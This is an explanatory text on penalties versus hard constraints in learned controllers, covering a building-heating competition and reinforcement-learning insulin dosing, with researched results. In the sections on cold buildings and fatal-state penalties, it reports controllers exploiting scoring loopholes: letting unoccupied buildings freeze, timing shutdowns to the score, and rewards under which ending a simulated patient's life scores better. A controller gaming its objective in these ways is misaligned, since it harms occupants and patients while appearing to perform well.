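A heating system can always save energy by letting people get cold. Designers can prevent this with a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures or a constraint that forbids them. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared the two in otherwise identical controllers. When a program calculated each action from a model of the building, a large enough penalty gave the same results as a constraint. But when a neural network learned the task with PPO, a constraint kept rooms comfortable from the start, a penalty with an adjustable weight did best after long training, and a fixed penalty never reliably kept rooms comfortable, although its weight should have been large enough in theory.

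### The task and the score

The controllers were built for a competition with a final deadline in January 2027. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which entrants must build a single controller that can run unfamiliar office buildings. Entrants receive 30 training scenarios, covering six simulated buildings with weather from five places each. The organisers test the controller on six hidden buildings with weather from five other places. Each scenario lasts 30 days, and the controller acts every five minutes.

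Each building has several zones, such as rooms. An air handler sends air at one temperature to all the zones it serves. Each zone has a damper that sets how much of this air it gets and a hot-water coil that can warm the air on its way in. The simulator enforces minimum ventilation, so a controller can't save energy by shutting off the air.

The loss at each step combines three terms:

loss = 0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

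The score is the average loss per step, so lower is better. Comfort loss is zero if every occupied zone is within its comfort range. Outside the range, it grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 °C and with the square of the deviation beyond that. Zones with more people count for more.

The simulator comes from *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which defines comfort in terms of work performance. The paper cites research in which people did office tasks best at around 21 to 24 °C. Its original comfort loss levelled off at a maximum once a room became intolerable. Letting the room get even colder then added almost nothing to the loss, so a controller could save energy by no longer heating it. The competition's version has no maximum, which removes this incentive.

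The same paper warns that weighting energy too heavily can waste energy. With a combined weight of 0.6 or more on energy and carbon, the controller may lower the hot-water temperature to save gas. The zones then need more air to stay warm, and the fans use much more electricity later. In the competition, energy and carbon have a combined weight of 0.4.

### Shadow prices and exact penalties

Suppose a controller loses 2 points for each unit of heating, and the amount of heating, x, must be at least 1. The shadow price of this requirement is the rate at which the controller loses points by meeting it slightly better, which here is 2 points per unit.

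Now replace the requirement with a penalty of w points per unit of shortfall. For x between 0 and 1, the total to minimise is

2x + w·(1 − x)

Each extra unit of heating adds 2 points of cost and removes w points of penalty, so the best x is 1 if w is above 2 and 0 if w is below 2. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty, because any weight above the shadow price (here 2) gives the same solution as the constraint.

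A penalty on the squared shortfall behaves differently. The total is then

2x + w·(1 − x)²

and for w above 1 the best x is 1 − 1/w. Close to the requirement, the shortfall is small and its square is tiny, so the last bit of heating always costs more than it saves.

| Weight w | Best x, plain shortfall | Best x, squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
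| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The squared penalty never fully meets the requirement, but it loses less heating than the plain penalty if the designer has underestimated the shadow price. At a weight of 1.5, it still provides a third of the heating, while the plain penalty provides none. The competition's comfort loss is a plain penalty up to 5 °C, so it can be exact in the range that matters most.

A real building has many shadow prices because some rooms are harder to heat than others. If a second room has a shadow price of 5 points per unit, a controller with a penalty weight of 3 heats the first room fully and leaves the second cold. A single weight protects every room only if it exceeds the highest shadow price in the building.

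### A controller that plans ahead

Chen and colleagues first tested model predictive control, a standard method in which a program predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the cheapest. Their version looks one step, or five minutes, ahead. It predicts each zone's next temperature T′ as

T′ = (T + d + γ·(G·Ts + H)) / (1 + γ·G)

T is the current temperature; d is the drift caused by weather, sunshine and people; G is the airflow in watts per degree; Ts is the temperature of the supplied air; and H is the heat from the coil. The factor γ measures how strongly the zone responds to heat. The program keeps re-estimating γ and d from the building's readings.

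Suppose a room is at 19.5 °C and must be at least 20 °C, with d = −0.2, γ = 0.001, G = 100 and Ts = 18. Without coil heat, the next temperature is 21.1/1.1, or about 19.2 °C. Reaching 20 °C takes 900 W of coil heat.

With a hard constraint, the program can choose only actions that meet the requirement, here at least 900 W at this airflow. If no action can meet it, as may happen on a cold morning, the program minimises the shortfall first and the cost second. With a soft constraint, the program can choose any action, but it adds a penalty for each degree of predicted shortfall. Chen and colleagues express this penalty, w, in watts per degree.

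In the example, an extra degree takes 1,100 W. If the cost counts watts of coil heat, the shadow price is 1,100 W per degree. A penalty weight of 1,000 therefore leaves the room unheated, while a weight of 3,000 heats it to 20 °C. A larger room that responds a fifth as strongly needs 5,100 W per degree, so a weight of 3,000 would leave it cold.

These are the measured results, in thousandths of a point per step. The comfort figures include the weight of 0.6.

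| Controller | 30 training scenarios: comfort / energy and carbon / total | 48 unseen buildings: comfort / energy and carbon / total |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.16 / 8.34 / 8.50 | 0.59 / 10.47 / 11.06 |
| Soft, w = 100,000 | 0.16 / 8.34 / 8.50 | 0.59 / 10.47 / 11.06 |
| Soft, w = 10,000 | 0.16 / 8.32 / 8.48 | 1.10 / 10.39 / 11.49 |
| Soft, w = 3,000 | 1.04 / 8.10 / 9.14 | 44.75 / 8.21 / 52.97 |
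| Soft, w = 1,000 | 137.5 / 4.64 / 142.2 | 629.0 / 1.89 / 630.9 |

At a penalty weight of 100,000, the soft and hard constraints gave the same figures, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. On the training scenarios, a weight of 3,000 saved about 3% of energy and carbon but raised the comfort loss more than sixfold, so the total was 7.5% worse. At 1,000, the controller did little to maintain comfort, and the total was about 17 times as high as with the hard constraint.

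The comfort loss probably rises so steeply partly because the program covers only the next five minutes. Added heat keeps the room warmer for longer than that, but the program includes the full cost of that heat and only the first five minutes of its benefit. A program with a longer horizon might therefore work with a smaller weight. Chen and colleagues list the short horizon as a limitation and didn't test a longer one.

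An unnecessarily large penalty weight did no harm here, because the program solves each step's problem almost exactly and doesn't have to learn. In the hazard courses and the driving examples, however, an excessive penalty could stop a controller from ever learning its task.

### When discomfort is worth the saving

The weights in the table are in watts per degree, so they can't be compared directly with the competition's comfort weight of 0.6. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the shadow price in the units of the score. When the planner's weight fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training scenarios, weighted comfort loss rose by 0.88 thousandths. Dividing by 0.6 gives a rise of 1.47 thousandths in unweighted comfort loss. Energy and carbon fell by 0.22 thousandths, so the saving per unit of comfort loss was 0.22/1.47, or about 0.15.

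The competition's weight of 0.6 is about 3.9 times this price, so in the competition it pays to keep people comfortable. With a much smaller weight, it wouldn't. The researchers recalculated the scores of the same runs with smaller comfort weights, which is legitimate because the controllers never use the score:

| Comfort weight in the score | Best soft constraint compared with the hard constraint |
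|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.2 | About the same |
| 0.06 | 1.8% better |
| 0.02 | 2.5% better |
| 0.006 | 28% better |

The crossover is at about 0.15, which matches the estimated shadow price. Both numbers come from the same pair of runs, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The estimate is also an average over 30 scenarios and a range of weights, so the shadow price of removing the last bit of discomfort in a difficult room could be considerably higher.

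A hard constraint is thus a poor choice for a requirement that is worth less than the resources needed to meet it. At a comfort weight of 0.006, the constraint wastes energy on comfort that the designer hardly values.

### Why a tuned weight failed on new buildings

On the training scenarios, the best soft constraint had a weight of 10,000 and scored 0.2% better than the hard constraint. Chen and colleagues then generated 48 new buildings with different weather, and on these the same weight scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint. It scored more than 1% worse in only six buildings, and the loss depended on the climate. It was 11.6% in Phoenix, 4.9% in Minneapolis and 3.8% in Fairbanks, and there was no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore.

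A weight of 3,000 failed much more badly. It had seemed to sacrifice a modest amount of comfort to save energy on the training scenarios, but on the new buildings its total was nearly five times that of the hard constraint.

The researchers explain this by shadow prices that vary with building and climate. The relevant prices are in the planner's units, watts per degree. In the score's units, the shadow price of comfort doesn't seem to have been higher in the new buildings. The same calculation as before, applied to the weights of 100,000 and 10,000, gives only about 0.09. The competition's weight of 0.6 was therefore still large enough, and the problem was the planner's own weight.

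This loss did not appear in the competition's hidden buildings, where the hard constraint scored 0.01185 on the public leaderboard and the soft constraint with a weight of 10,000 scored 0.01184. The leaderboard gives only one total per entry, so large differences in a few buildings could cancel out, but the result suggests that a tuned weight can transfer well if the new buildings resemble the old ones. Nobody can know in advance whether they will, so a very large weight or a hard constraint is safer.

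Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, review the wider field and similarly conclude that a cost function tuned to one building can't simply be moved to another. They also describe an air-handling controller, trained with PPO, whose reward needs no weighted term for air quality because a fixed rule overrides any action that would raise carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

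Voltage control requires the same choice of weight. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) found that, on a simulated network, an adjustable weight reduced the share of voltage readings outside the limits only from 0.49% to 0.41% and slightly increased power losses.

A constraint needs no weight, but it needs a model that fits the building. Shieh and Fu (2026), in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, tested how much this matters in another competition entry. Their controller starts with estimates based on the floor plan and corrects them from sensor readings. With neither the floor-plan estimates nor the corrections, its score was 20% to 42% worse on three sets of unseen buildings. Using either one alone recovered most of that loss. In a different simulator, the floor-plan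 estimates alone worked poorly, so corrections from sensor readings are probably more dependable.

### Three ways to train a network

Chen and colleagues next used PPO to train a small network that chooses each zone's airflow and coil heat, while the planner still chooses the air-handler settings. The same network serves every zone, which lets it work in buildings of any size. Its inputs include the model's prediction of how far the zone will be outside its comfort range. They trained it in three ways:

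- **Fixed penalty:** the reward is the competition's loss with its sign reversed, so comfort keeps its weight of 0.6.
- **Lagrangian:** a multiplier on the comfort term starts at 1 and rises while the weighted comfort loss exceeds a limit of 0.3 thousandths per step.
- **Projection:** the reward is the same as for the fixed penalty, but the program replaces each action with the nearest one that the model predicts will keep the zone comfortable.

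In the earlier example, if the network outputs 500 W and the model requires 900 W at that airflow, the projection moves the action to the nearest permitted combination of airflow and heat. If no permitted combination exists, the controller applies the network's action unchanged.

The test consisted of the first seven days of four scenarios that the network hadn't trained on. There were three runs per method up to 400,000 steps, which correspond to about 46 months of building operation. Two further runs per method continued to 1.2 million steps and then to 3 million. The figures are again in thousandths, with total loss first and the comfort part second:

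| Training steps | Runs | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 150,000 | 3 | 68.8 / 11.3 | 67.1 / 8.7 | 54.0 / 0.12 |
| 400,000 | 3 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 2 | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
| 3 million | 2 | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

Early in training, after 50,000 steps, comfort loss was about 150 times as high with the other two methods as with projection. Much of the next stage of their training went into learning to keep rooms comfortable, while training with projection could focus on energy and carbon.

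By 400,000 steps, the methods' total losses were no longer clearly different. Losses in the three projection runs ranged from 33 to 52, and the averages of both other methods fell within that range. At 1.2 million steps, the two Lagrangian runs had losses of 34 and 41 and the two projection runs both had losses of 40, so the Lagrangian method's lead was small and uncertain.

The difference is clearer at 3 million steps, where the Lagrangian runs scored 21 and 35, while the projection runs had worsened to 58 and 56. Two runs per method are very few, but both projection runs deteriorated in the same way.

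With the fixed penalty, comfort improved until 400,000 steps and then got worse, ending about where it began. Subtracting the comfort part from the total at 3 million steps leaves 25.9 for energy and carbon with the fixed penalty and 26.4 with the Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian controller removed more than 90% of the comfort loss while adding about 2% to energy and carbon.

The Lagrangian method had the lowest total, but its comfort loss in the final test was 1.6, about five times its limit of 0.3. During training, comfort loss fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty, so the multiplier kept rising and ended at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. Wagner and colleagues found a similar one-way rise when they set the limit to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the chosen limit and step size.

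### Possible causes

The fixed penalty's failure is surprising. Its weight was well above the estimated shadow price, so the best policy under this reward keeps people comfortable. As in the hazard courses, however, training may not find that policy.

Chen and colleagues suspect that a shared reward caused the problem. At each step, every zone receives the same reward for the whole building. If one room out of 20 gets too cold, the shared reward falls slightly, and the network gets the same feedback about the 19 good decisions as about the bad one. A high multiplier would make the cold room's effect easier to detect. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving each zone its own reward.

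They also didn't try a larger fixed weight. The Lagrangian multiplier had already reached 19 to 30 after 400,000 steps, so a fixed penalty 20 or 30 times as large would have been a natural comparison. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the network needed a weight that changes during training or just a much larger fixed one.

Another study suggests that a large fixed weight can work. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO controller with a weight of 0.99 on comfort and 0.01 on energy. All eight zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C throughout a simulated year. Unlike in the competition, the controller set target temperatures and relied on the heating and cooling equipment to reach them, so the result may not apply there.

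The cause of the projection method's decline is also unknown. Chen and colleagues found that only energy use and carbon emissions rose, while comfort stayed almost constant. Both also rose in training, so the problem wasn't limited to the test scenarios. The decline was gradual and didn't begin when they restarted the optimiser. The network's random exploration was decreasing at the time.

Their suggested explanation is that PPO evaluates one action while the building receives another. If the projection raises network outputs of 100 W and 500 W to 900 W, both earn the same reward. PPO still attributes that reward to the network's original output, so it may misjudge which outputs are good. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a related problem in energy storage, where a separate controller corrected the learned controller's actions. The limits held, but the learned controller got too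 little feedback, and its designers added a penalty to the reward.

None of the learned controllers came close to the planner in the competition, where lower scores are better. On the public leaderboard, after 1.2 million training steps, the Lagrangian version scored 0.0354, projection 0.0499 and the fixed penalty 0.0585. The planner with a hard constraint scored 0.01185, and Shieh and Fu's model-based controller scored 0.00996. The organisers' hand-written controller scored 0.064, only slightly worse than the fixed penalty. An engineer who already has a model good enough for projection should therefore probably try planning with it first.

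### Cold buildings that score well

The competition's comfort term covers only the hours when someone is in the building. On a winter weekend, an entrant can let the rooms get extremely cold without losing any comfort points, and the simulator doesn't model frozen pipes. Frost protection therefore has a weight of zero in the score, below any shadow price, so a controller gains no points by providing it.

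Shieh and Fu measured how much their controller's score worsened when it also aimed to keep empty zones above 5 °C. The score got worse by about 2%, 5% and 1% on their three sets of buildings, with the 5% on the set with the harshest weather. This loss is small compared with the damage from a burst pipe, but an entrant would still lose points.

The controller also exploits the timing of the comfort term. On weekdays, it switches off the air handlers and pump around the evening hour when the building starts being scored as empty. This may be harmless in practice, but the shutdown time depends on the scoring schedule rather than on when people actually leave.

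The energy term also has a loophole. The simulator calculates boiler gas use from the requested water temperature, but the heating coils use the actual temperature of the water in the tank. If a controller requests cooler water than the tank contains, the energy term therefore leaves out some of the heat it uses. When Shieh and Fu corrected the calculation, the organisers' hand-written controller scored 5.6% worse, but Shieh and Fu's own controller scored no worse.

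### Comfort measures that can't be compared

Studies of heating and ventilation report comfort in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list several:

| Reported comfort result | Reported saving | What the comfort result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 °C impact on comfort | About 12% of heating energy | Whether this is an average or a maximum |
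| Within 1.2 °C of the target temperature | Up to 45% of energy cost | How often the room was near that limit |
| Predicted comfort index within the standard range for 92% of occupied hours | 17.8% of energy | How bad the other 8% were |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10% | Not given with this result | Actual complaints, since a formula supplies the figure |

The last study in the table reports a minimum of 3.4% of people dissatisfied in summer. In the standard formula, this share never falls below 5%, because some people are unhappy at any temperature. The 3.4% must therefore come from a different calculation or a mistake, and comparing it with another study's 6% would be misleading.

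The choice of measure can change the conclusions drawn from a single experiment. Ziadi and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and a set of hand-written rules in a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco. They measured the share of ten-minute steps in which any zone was outside 20 to 26 °C. They also added up degree-hours outside that range, so a zone that is 2 °C outside it for three hours counts as 6.

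| Controller | Steps with any zone outside the range | Median degree-hours per zone in a year | Energy saved compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.4% | 615 | 2.4% |
| SAC | 37.8% | 4,513 | 27.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 46.6% | Not stated in the text | – |

SAC was about two and a half times as bad as PPO by the share of steps, and more than seven times as bad by degree-hours. One crowded zone accumulated 10,713 degree-hours under SAC. Since no zone can have been outside the range for more than 37.8% of the year, this zone must have been more than 3 °C too hot or too cold on average when it was outside the range. The share of steps alone would make SAC look better than the hand-written rules in both comfort and energy, but it doesn't measure how far a zone was outside the range.

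Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the permitted temperature range and report violations in the same terms as any safety guarantee. Researchers should also report violations and guarantees for the same controller. Ziadi and colleagues certify that one version of their PPO controller, with a comfort weight of 0.99, keeps temperatures in range with a margin of 2 °C, but the version in the table is a different one and left the range in 15.4% of steps. The certificate also relies on sensitivities estimated from recorded data, so it applies only to conditions similar to those recorded. They don't report how much energy the certified version used, so a building owner can't tell whether the extra comfort was worth the energy.

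## Insulin dosing: good averages and rare dangerous lows

Too much insulin can kill a person within hours, while too little usually causes harm over years. A controller that doses insulin can therefore keep glucose in the normal range for more of the day and still become more dangerous. Designers try to prevent this by penalizing low glucose more heavily than high glucose and adding a very large penalty for a fatal state. In one study of simulated patients, the fatal-state penalty cut catastrophic failures by about 95%, but the researchers also had to discard many dangerous networks after training. Constraints can also fail, because controllers that met their limits on one simulated patient broke them on others.

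### Slow insulin and unannounced meals

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures glucose every five minutes, a controller chooses a dose and a pump delivers it. The insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, and the pump can't remove it. If the controller keeps adding doses before the earlier ones have taken effect, the combined doses can push glucose dangerously low.

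Meals raise glucose faster than the pump's insulin can lower it, so users of commercial systems are generally asked to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Most of the learned controllers described here don't get this information and have to detect a meal from the sensor readings, when glucose is already rising.

Huang, Fu and colleagues warn in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) that severely low blood glucose can be fatal within six hours. Prolonged high glucose damages blood vessels, eyes, kidneys and nerves. An extreme lack of insulin can also kill quickly by making the blood acidic, but a slightly cautious controller does not usually cause this.

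### Time in range and time below range

Doctors long relied on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. Highs and lows can cancel out in that average. Continuous sensors made it practical to measure the share of time in each glucose range, and *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* describes how these measures became standard. *Time in range* gives the targets that an international panel set in 2019 for most people with diabetes, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL):

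| Measure | Target share of time | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| In range, 70–180 mg/dL | Over 70% | Over 16.8 hours |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Under 4% | Under 58 minutes |
| Below 54 mg/dL | Under 1% | Under 14 minutes |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Under 25% | Under 6 hours |

For frail patients, the panel accepted 50% of time in range but allowed only 1% below 70.

Suppose a controller keeps glucose in range 68% of the time, with 30% above the range and 2% below it, including 0.2% below 54 mg/dL. After its designers make it dose more aggressively, time in range rises to 76% and time above falls to 20%, but time below doubles to 4%, including 1.5% below 54 mg/dL. The controller now meets the target for time in range, but the patient spends about 22 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, up from about 3.

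Like any violation rate per step, the percentage of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL does not distinguish frequent short lows from rare long ones. A figure of 0.1% could mean 1.4 minutes every day or a single low of 2.4 hours every 100 days.

### Penalties that count lows more heavily

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used a risk function by Magni and colleagues as the penalty at each step. For a glucose level b in mg/dL, it is

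risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket and a constant of 3.35506, so it doesn't give the value of 25 that Fox and colleagues state for both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The version above gives 25 at both. At 70, for example, ln b is 4.248, which becomes 3.348 when raised to the power 0.8353. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.445, multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581, and ten times the square of that is 25.0.

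*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* sets this function beside another common one, the blood glucose risk index by Kovatchev and colleagues:

risk(b) = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381))²

| | Magni | Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at 50 mg/dL | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Risk at 70 mg/dL | 25.0 | 7.8 |
| Risk at 180 mg/dL | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Level with zero risk | 139 mg/dL | 113 mg/dL |
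| High level with the same risk as 50 mg/dL | 400 mg/dL | 250 mg/dL |

Magni's function penalises an hour at a glucose level of 50 mg/dL as much as 16 hours at 180 mg/dL, but Kovatchev's penalises it only as much as about 3 hours at 180. Kovatchev's function also gives its smallest penalty at a lower glucose level, from which a smaller drop leads to a low. A controller trained on it should therefore cause more lows, although both functions are meant to penalise lows heavily.

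Some recent reward functions hardly distinguish between lows and highs. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* subtracts 10 points whenever glucose is outside 80 to 180, so readings of 181 and 30 receive the same penalty. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, the glucose reward is −1 for every reading below 70, so a reading far below 70 is penalized no more than one just below it.

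### The penalty for a fatal state

The reward in Fox and colleagues' study is the negative of the risk, so it is never positive. Losses add up over a long life, and the controller could get a better return by killing the simulated patient early. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000, which ended the episode. Keeping the patient alive at a typical risk of 8 per step loses only about 800 points in total with their discount factor of 0.99, so the penalty is easily large enough.

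A positive reward for every step of survival has a similar effect. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained network to a new patient, they removed the penalty and added 100 points to every reward. With this addition, any step with glucose between about 36 and 573 has a positive reward under Magni's function.

Huang and colleagues subtract only 15 points when glucose falls below 40, which ends the simulated day. Their other rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a fatal low at midday also loses the controller up to 144 points from the rest of the day. An hour before midnight, it loses at most 12 points besides the penalty. Similarly, the driving controller CaRL lost very little reward if it crashed near the end of a route. The earlier reward that Huang and colleagues modified ranged from −1 to 0. Under that reward, if a severe low ends the day, the controller scores higher by causing one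 whenever it expects to lose more than 15 points by continuing.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) subtracts 15,000 points when the predicted glucose is 39 or less, and claims that this forces the controller to dose cautiously. Fox and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because some of their controllers still failed with a penalty of 100,000.

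### Fox and colleagues' results

Fox and colleagues trained controllers with SAC in the UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. The simulator calculates how glucose moves through the gut, liver and blood. The version they used has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. The network receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. Meals vary in number, size and timing.

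They compared it with three simpler controllers. Basal-bolus treatment imitates an ideal patient, who takes a steady background dose plus a calculated dose at each meal. PID control is the basis of several commercial pumps, and the third controller combines it with the calculated meal doses. The glucose figures are medians, and a failure is a ten-day run in which glucose falls below 5 mg/dL:

| Controller | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Runs with a failure |
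|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without meal announcements* | | | | |
| PID | 71.7% | 1.98% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| Learned | 72.7% | 0.73% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| *With meal announcements* | | | | |
| Basal-bolus | 71.1% | 2.60% | 23.9% | 0.26% |
| PID | 76.5% | 3.23% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Learned | 77.1% | 0.00% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

With meal announcements, PID had more time in range than basal-bolus treatment but also more lows. The learned controller matched PID's time in range with almost no lows but more highs, as expected from Magni's function. The paper's headline result is that this controller cut median risk by nearly 50% compared with basal-bolus treatment. Without meal announcements, the learned controller's median risk was 27% lower than PID's.

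The controllers that work without announcements have failure rates too close to rank, since 0.07% is about 6 of 9,000 runs and 0.12% is about 11. Neither rate is low enough for a medical device. If 0.07% applied to every ten days of use, about one patient in 40 would have a failure each year. However, the simulated patients never eat when their glucose drops, which is how real patients often prevent a disaster.

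The penalty was one of several measures that made failures rare:

| Measure | Virtual patients tested | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a fatal state | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| New random meals and sensor noise in each training episode | 7 | 2.05% | 0.15% |
| Half of the network's output range means "no insulin" | 1 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Rejecting networks that let glucose fall below 30 in a validation test | 30 | Nearly 20% | 0.07% |

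The patients differ between rows, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. In the last row, almost half of the test runs failed when Fox and colleagues used the final network from each training run, even though these networks had trained with the penalty. Performance rose and fell so much during training that choosing the right moment to stop was essential.

Fox and colleagues also adapted networks from one patient to another, and these had 20 failures in 9,000 ten-day runs. The first 450 runs, more than 12 years of simulated treatment, contained none. A controller that fails at the overall rate has a 37% chance of completing 450 runs without a failure. Three-day runs produced only 5 failures. The failure rate per day was nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from less time at risk, although Fox and colleagues take it as a sign that longer runs fail more often.

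### Limits on the dose

A limit or penalty on the dose itself applies immediately, whereas a penalty for low glucose arrives long after the dose that caused it. The cardiac surgery controller loses 0.001 × a² points for an action of size a, so it loses 0.1 points for an action of 10 and 0.4 for one of 20. This discourages large corrections, but it also penalises large doses that the patient needs.

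*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas* caps the infusion at 0.09 units per minute, or 5.4 units an hour, whatever the patient's weight. This cap is the highest rate in the records of six patients. Among Fox and colleagues' virtual patients, one unit lowers glucose by about 26 mg/dL in one adult and 103 mg/dL in one child, so an hour at the cap would lower the adult's glucose by about 140 mg/dL and could easily kill the child. Fox and colleagues instead scaled the range of doses to each patient. Removing this scaling raised the median risk by 13% on four difficult patients.

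A limit can also be based on an existing treatment. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) train a controller on records of past treatment and keep its doses close to a safe strategy. Patients can adjust the controller to their preferences with a sliding scale. In simulated patients who marked their meals in the records, time in range after meals rose by 10%.

### Filters that forecast glucose

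A safety filter can limit doses based on their predicted effect instead of their size. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a filter that forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes and reduces or rejects doses that could cause a low. In simulation, this cut the risk of lows by more than 60% compared with other controllers and raised time in range. But much of a dose's effect comes after the first 30 minutes, so preventing later lows still depends on the controller.

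*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines guidance in advance with corrections afterwards. Huang and colleagues object that those corrections respond only to the current reading and so can't prevent a low. Their own filter simulates 30 possible dose sequences over the next half hour, discards any that take glucose below 54 and picks the best of the rest. If none is safe, a fixed formula adjusts the dose, stopping insulin completely if glucose is already below 54.

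They tested PPO with and without this filter on ten adults and ten children from the same simulator, alongside basal-bolus treatment with meal announcements:

| Patients and controller | In range | Below 70 | Below 54 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, basal-bolus | 69.9% | 0.95% | 0.09% | 32.7% |
| Adults, PPO | 70.0% | 1.43% | 0.11% | 28.6% |
| Adults, PPO with filter | 72.5% | 1.62% | 0.10% | 23.9% |
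| Children, basal-bolus | 66.5% | 7.95% | 1.94% | 25.2% |
| Children, PPO | 53.2% | 3.51% | 0.29% | 43.3% |
| Children, PPO with filter | 55.2% | 3.21% | 0.19% | 41.6% |

In adults, the filter increased time in range by 2.5 percentage points but didn't reduce lows. The gain is uncertain because the published shares of time should total 100%, but they add up to 98.0% for PPO with the filter and 103.5% for basal-bolus treatment.

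Basal-bolus treatment kept children's glucose in range for longer than the two learned controllers did, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it was clearly better for children. However, it exceeded both limits on low glucose. The learned controllers met both limits but left the children with high glucose over 40% of the time, so a doctor might reject all three treatments.

They also made the penalty rise smoothly between 70 and 40 instead of jumping at 40. Training then converged faster and fluctuated less. But they compared the versions by return, which each version calculates differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smoother penalty prevented lows.

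### Constraints that fail on new patients

A comfort penalty tuned on some buildings failed in others, and patients differ at least as much as buildings do. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers with eight constrained methods. Each controller trained on a single virtual patient, then treated nine others of the same diabetes type without further training. The controllers recommend meal-time insulin and food instead of running the pump directly. The aim was over 80% of time in range and a Kovatchev risk index below 5:

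| Method | Training patient: in range / risk | New patients: in range / risk |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% / 4.09 | 76.7% / 5.72 |
| PPO with Lagrangian multiplier | 85.3% / 4.07 | 75.2% / 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% / 4.70 | 74.1% / 6.40 |

Seven of the eight methods met both requirements on the training patient, but none met either requirement on the new patients. Training on only one patient makes this a severe test, and more varied training might narrow the gap, as it did for driving. The risk index combines low and high blood glucose, so these figures don't show which got worse.

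Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that uses a personalised two-hour forecast. It makes doses that are forecast to take glucose below 80 less likely, but does not rule them out. This threshold is 10 above the limit of 70, so if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 in at most 5% of cases, a dose that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose above 70 over those two hours.

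For type 1 diabetes, adding the filter to the Lagrangian method raised time in range by 8 percentage points to 85.6% and lowered the risk index to 3.96. These gains may not carry over to an automatic pump, because the filter also recommends carbohydrates when glucose drops below 60, and a pump can't deliver them. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made control worse. It gave large doses for high glucose, which caused a low, and then recommended food, which sent glucose back up.

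### Evidence from people

All the performance figures above come from simulated patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a 2023 trial in which a learned system adjusted the insulin of 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had a severe low. The trial had no comparison group, and with only 16 patients, the absence of severe lows is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% of patients. Adjusting insulin regimens, as this system did, is also easier than controlling a pump every five minutes.

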